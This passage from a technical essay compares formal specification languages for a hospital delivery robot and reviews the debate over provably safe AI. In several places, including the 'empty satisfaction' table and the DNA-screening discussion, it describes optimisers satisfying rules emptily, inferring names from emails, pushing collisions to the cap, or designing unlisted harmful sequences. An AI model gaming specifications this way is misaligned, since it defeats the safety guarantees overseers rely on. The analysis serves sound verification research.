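LTL states the ward rule as G ¬restricted. It has no clock, but the steps have a fixed length, so the charger rule becomes G(charger ∨ X charger ∨ X X charger ∨ …), with 61 terms in the brackets. STL needs only a time interval. If r is the distance to the restricted ward and c the distance to the charger, both in metres, the two rules are:

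G(r > 0) and G F_[0,600](c < 0.1)

STL also gives the margin by which the robot satisfies a rule, called the robustness. If the robot's closest approach to the ward is 2 metres, the robustness of the ward rule is 2.

PCTL is the only one of the five that states the collision rule directly:

P≥1(G(depart → P≤0.001(¬charger U contact)))

Here "depart" is true at the first step of each trip. The simpler formula P≤0.001(F contact) limits the chance of ever colliding, so it would be wrong for a robot that keeps making trips. At one collision per thousand trips, the chance of at least one in the first thousand is about 63 per cent. Writing the formula also exposes an ambiguity in the English. Suppose one trip in ten is at night, and the robot collides on 1 per cent of night trips and never by day. It averages one collision per thousand trips but violates the formula, which applies the limit to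 every departure.

Preconditions and postconditions need a safe set S, as in the aircraft example. For the ward and charger rules, the claim is {situation in S} one step {situation in S}, where S excludes any situation in which the robot is in the restricted ward or has been away from the charger for more than 600 seconds. A refinement type can put the same condition on the function that computes the step. Hoare logic needs pre-expectations to limit the collision rate, and plain refinement types can't limit any rate.

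The rule about names needs an extension in every language:

| Language | Restricted ward | Charger | Collision rate | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre- and postconditions | with a safe set | with a safe set and a clock variable | with pre-expectations | with relational Hoare logic |
| Refinement types | with a safe set | with a safe set and a clock variable | not in plain types | with relational types |
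| LTL | directly | directly, in steps | with a probability bound in front | with HyperLTL |
| STL | directly, with a margin | directly, in seconds | with a probability bound in front | with HyperSTL |
| PCTL | directly | directly, in steps | directly | with HyperPCTL |

For a policy π that looks only at the patient's record, the relational version of the Hoare triple is short:

{x₁ and x₂ agree on everything but the name} a₁ := π(x₁), a₂ := π(x₂) {a₁ = a₂}

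If a rule requires a policy to treat patients who differ only in name the same way, an engineer can satisfy it by leaving the name out of the policy's input type. But if the record includes an email address that contains the name, hardly any two patients differ only in name. The rule then constrains almost nothing, and an optimiser that gains from treating some names differently can read them from the address.

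The languages also differ in what somebody else has to supply, and in how an optimiser can satisfy them emptily:

| Language | What it judges | Time | Probability | Margins | Who supplies the predicates | Model needed | Empty satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre- and postconditions | one call | none | none | none, only inequalities | the contract's author, or a second network | none for one call; the physics for a whole run | return 0 when the contract asks only for a non-negative result |
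| Refinement types | every call, through the types of its values | none | none | none, only inequalities | the author of the type | as for contracts | always give a harmless, useless dose |
| LTL | one run | order and steps | none | none | a labelling function | none for a recorded run; all possible transitions for a proof | park where no request can arrive |
| STL | one run of signals | intervals in seconds | none | robustness value | sensors, with thresholds from the author | none for a recorded run; the dynamics for a proof | touch the track once every 60 steps |
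| PCTL | the distribution over runs | steps and deadlines | direct | none | labels in the model | a Markov chain or MDP with its probabilities | keep a few units on the shelf so that it is never "empty" |

### Relations between runs

No LTL or STL formula can express the rule about names. Each formula accepts some set T of traces, and a robot passes if all its traces are in T. Suppose every trip serves either Anna or Bea, and is either quick or slow. A robot that is quick for both patients treats them alike, and so does one that is slow for both. A formula that accepts both robots must have all four traces in T. It therefore also accepts a robot that is quick for Anna and slow for Bea, which breaks the rule. The same argument applies to plain contracts and refinement types, with input-output pairs in place of traces.

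PCTL isn't limited to sets of traces, but it can only compare a probability with a fixed number. It can require a quick delivery with probability between 0.90 and 0.95 for each patient, but not that the two probabilities be equal, whatever they are. Suppose the robot is quick with probability p for Anna and q for Bea. A PCTL formula contains finitely many bounds, so there are different values of p and q with no bound between them, or between 1 − p and 1 − q. The formula then has the same truth value as it would if p and q were equal.

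Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL to remove this limit from LTL. A HyperLTL formula names several traces and marks each predicate with the trace it belongs to. The rule about names becomes

∀π. ∀π′. same(π, π′) → G(act_π ↔ act_π′)

where "same" means that the two patients' records agree on everything but the name, and "act" stands for each predicate about the robot's actions. The formula has the form of observational determinism, a security policy under which a program's public outputs depend only on its public inputs.

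Requiring the robot to act the same way in every run is too strict for a busy corridor. If it waits for a pedestrian on one of Anna's trips but not on another, those two runs already differ. A weaker formula, beginning ∀π. ∃π′, requires that for each of Anna's runs there is a run for Bea in which the robot acts the same way. But this formula checks only whether such a run is possible, not how often it happens. If the robot is quick on 90 per cent of Anna's trips and 10 per cent of Bea's, the formula may still hold, because both patients can have a quick trip.

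*HyperPCTL* illustrates the same gap with two program threads that share a variable l. One thread counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets l to 2, while the other sets l to 1. A scheduler flips a coin before each step to decide which thread runs. Both final values are possible for every h. But l ends as 1 only if the counting thread finishes all its 2h + 2 steps first. This has probability 1/4 for h = 0 and 1/4,096 for h = 5, so anyone who sees enough outputs can estimate h.

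HyperPCTL can compare the probabilities themselves. It quantifies over starting states and lets the runs from them proceed independently, whereas a coupling pairs their random choices. For the robot, with a limit of 30 steps:

∀σ. ∀σ′. same(σ, σ′) → P(F≤30 delivered_σ) = P(F≤30 delivered_σ′)

Without the deadline, a robot that always reaches Anna in five minutes and Bea in nine would pass, since both deliveries have probability 1. Even with a deadline, two total probabilities can be equal when the probabilities at each step differ. In an example from the paper, one starting state reaches the target with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 and another with 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, although the first is more likely to get there at once. A stricter formula requires the probabilities to match at every step. Exact equality is hard for a trained network to achieve, but HyperPCTL allows subtraction,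 so an author can require the two probabilities to differ by at most 0.01.

### LTL, PCTL and PCTL*

Plain LTL cannot express probabilities, so a fairer comparison with PCTL allows one probability bound in front of an LTL formula, as in P≥0.9(φ). Even then, each language can express properties that the other can't.

PCTL can put one probability bound inside another. Suppose two robots drive from the pharmacy into a corridor, then turn left or right depending on a coin flip. The first flips the coin in the corridor. The second flips it in the pharmacy, so its state in the corridor already records the result, though the label doesn't show it. Both robots produce the same traces with the same probabilities, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas with a bound in front. The PCTL formula P≥1(X P≥0.5(X left)) separates them. It requires that after one step, the robot always has at least a 50 per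 cent chance of turning left next. The first robot satisfies this, but the second doesn't, because its coin may already have chosen right.

In the other direction, suppose a robot picks up insulin with probability x and another drug otherwise. It then drives down a corridor, and its state there doesn't record which drug it has. Finally, it enters the diabetes ward with probability y and another ward otherwise. The requirement is that drug and ward match on at least 90 per cent of trips:

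P≥0.9(F insulin ↔ F diabetes_ward)

The probability of a match is m = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). No PCTL formula is equivalent to this requirement:

1. In this model, the only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that PCTL can test are x, y, the products of x or 1 − x with y or 1 − y, and 1 minus each of these.
2. Infinitely many pairs (x, y) give m = 0.9, for example x = y ≈ 0.947. Any given PCTL formula has finitely many bounds, so for some such pair none of the testable probabilities equals a bound.
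3. A tiny change in x then moves m above or below 0.9 without moving any testable probability across a bound. The requirement changes its verdict but the PCTL formula doesn't.

PCTL* contains both LTL and PCTL, because it allows any LTL formula inside a probability bound and any such bound inside an LTL formula. It still follows one run at a time, so it can't express the rule about names.

### The cost of the extensions

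Checking PCTL* usually involves the same computationally intensive translation into automata as checking LTL. For a formula about two runs, a checker has to explore pairs of states. The chain for the blood-platelet policy has 5,209 states, which make about 27 million pairs. A formula about three runs would require exploring 141 billion triples.

HyperLTL model checking is decidable for finite systems, but according to Finkbeiner, each switch between "for all" and "there is" adds another exponential to the complexity. The strict version of the rule about names has no switch, so checking it takes comparatively little computation.

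A hospital might also want to check, before any training, whether its requirements contradict one another. For HyperLTL formulas that use only "for all" quantifiers, this check is as hard as it is for LTL. No algorithm can decide it for every formula of the form "for all … there is". *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ₁¹-complete* (2021) shows that for HyperLTL as a whole, the problem is far harder than deciding whether a program halts.

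Checking a Markov chain against a HyperPCTL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, but is PSPACE-hard in the length of the formula. Checking an MDP before training is much harder, because the formula has to cover many possible policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) proves that checking an MDP is undecidable if policies may use both memory and randomness. If they may use neither, the problem is decidable, and it is NP-complete for formulas stating that one suitable policy exists.

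Allowing only memoryless policies excludes some useful ones. Suppose a robot can either wait or enter a room, and should eventually enter with probability exactly 0.5. It has to flip a coin once and remember the result. Without memory, it would flip again at every step and almost surely enter. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) gives methods for policies with memory that can prove or refute some formulas but can't settle every case.

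### Contracts for the parts, a logic for the whole

As in the dosing example, an engineer can give the network a contract and use another logic for the system around it. Differential game logic, which André Platzer introduced in 2015, can describe a controller, an opponent and continuous motion in one formula. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, proposes it for learned controllers. A safety claim has this form:

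start condition → [(controller acts; opponent acts; physics runs for at most T seconds)*] safe

The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. Including all the weights of a network would make the proof infeasible, so Mitsch replaces the network with a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each situation.

Suppose the robot is d metres from the door of the restricted ward and drives towards it at v metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared or accelerate at up to the same rate, and its motor controller chooses twice a second. Stopping takes v²/2 metres. If the robot first accelerates for half a second, it needs v²/2 + v + 0.25 metres in all. At 1 metre per second, these distances are 0.5 and 1.75 metres. The envelope gives the network this contract:

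{d < v²/2 + v + 0.25} u := policy(d, v) {u = −1}

The network must brake when the precondition holds and may choose any acceleration otherwise. If d ≥ v²/2 at the start, the inequality still holds after every half-second, so the robot can always stop in time. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X can check that this argument holds over unlimited time, while a network verifier checks that the network satisfies the contract. The contract contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but Mitsch cites a method that extends them to non-linear ones.

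The envelope also accounts for the robot's stopping distance, which the STL rule G(r > 0) doesn't. At d = 0.3 and v = 1, the robot hasn't yet broken the STL rule because the distance is still positive, but it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it will enter the ward. Mitsch points out that an STL author has to work out such predictive conditions by hand, whereas a proof in differential game logic produces them. A trainer can include the margin d − v²/2, here −0.2, in the reward so that the learner is penalised before it reaches the ward.

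The proof assumes that the brakes perform as modelled. Mitsch's framework includes a monitor that compares the real motion with the model and switches to a fallback controller if they disagree. But on a wet floor that limits deceleration to 0.7 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.71 metres to stop. If it is only 0.5 metres from an obstacle, it can't stop in time however quickly the monitor reacts.

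Differential game logic assumes a worst-case opponent and gives no probabilities, but a PCTL bound can limit the probability that the proof's assumptions fail. If the proof needs a correct distance reading, and readings go wrong on at most one trip in 10,000 under a model of the sensor, the robot enters the ward on at most one trip in 10,000. The hospital asked for "never", so it has to decide whether this bound is enough.

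The framework is a sketch. Mitsch lists extracting an envelope from a trained network among the problems still to solve.

### The dispute over real-world harm

The hospital can define the facts used in its four rules from a floor plan, a charger, a contact sensor and patient records. "Do not harm anyone" has no comparable definition of harm, and researchers disagree about whether formal specifications can express such a rule.

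In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that specification languages can express enough to be useful. Their proposal combines a safety specification with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They suggest PCTL as one specification language and also allow hyperproperties and predicates computed by neural networks. On their scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything people might want in every context), hand-written rules for narrow properties, like the one about the ward, are at level 3.

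Their best argument is that a bound doesn't require exact prediction. A model can include all the actions a person might take without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof then has to cover every action. The model can also be wrong, as long as its error rate is bounded. If it fails with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To guarantee at most one collision per thousand 60-step trips on average, ε has to be below about 0.000017, even if the robot never collides in the model.

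Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that accurate enough models are possible. This argument is weaker because a harmful plan needs accurate predictions about only one course of action, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. The system's model might also exist only in a network's weights, where nobody can audit it. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets regulators and others challenge those assumptions.

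Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that the models and predicates don't exist for the threats that matter most. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Even with perfect software, about 40 per cent of missions would therefore fail.

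Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people requires simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to simulate a whole body are also missing, and a map of just a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is hard to specify because nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to inspect a machine closely to know that it is the one the proof describes.

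A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a broader claim than advocates make. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A check against a list of known sequences is an ordinary precondition and needs no model of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on probability, whereas Dickson describes advocates as mostly seeking a failure rate of zero.

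But the same paper also describes a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a bound, and Dickson's objection holds for that system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though he favours using AI to write verified software. The list is feasible because it covers only the sequences that someone has listed. An AI system trained to design sequences that pass the check would be rewarded for finding unlisted ones.

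Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to measurable stand-ins for harm, and they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by pushing further. That helps only if the system isn't also maximising something else. The delivery robot had a cap on collisions but also a score to raise, so its collisions rose to the cap.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as an area for research, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws and similar world models "remain challenging to construct". Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, agrees with part of the critics' case, writing that current methods for verifying agents during training either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale, and that those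 assumptions fail in open-ended settings.

Delgrange proposes that agents learn their world models and keep measuring how far to trust them. In one example, a warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The model's training data doesn't include the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. When the surroundings change, a language model would write a new world model as a PRISM program, and a model checker would test that model against the specification.

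Delgrange's proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and it doesn't define a predicate for harm. It also suggests rewarding the language model when the programs it writes as world models pass verification. A program that leaves out forklifts is easier to prove safe than one that includes them, so the reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts what the robot encounters.
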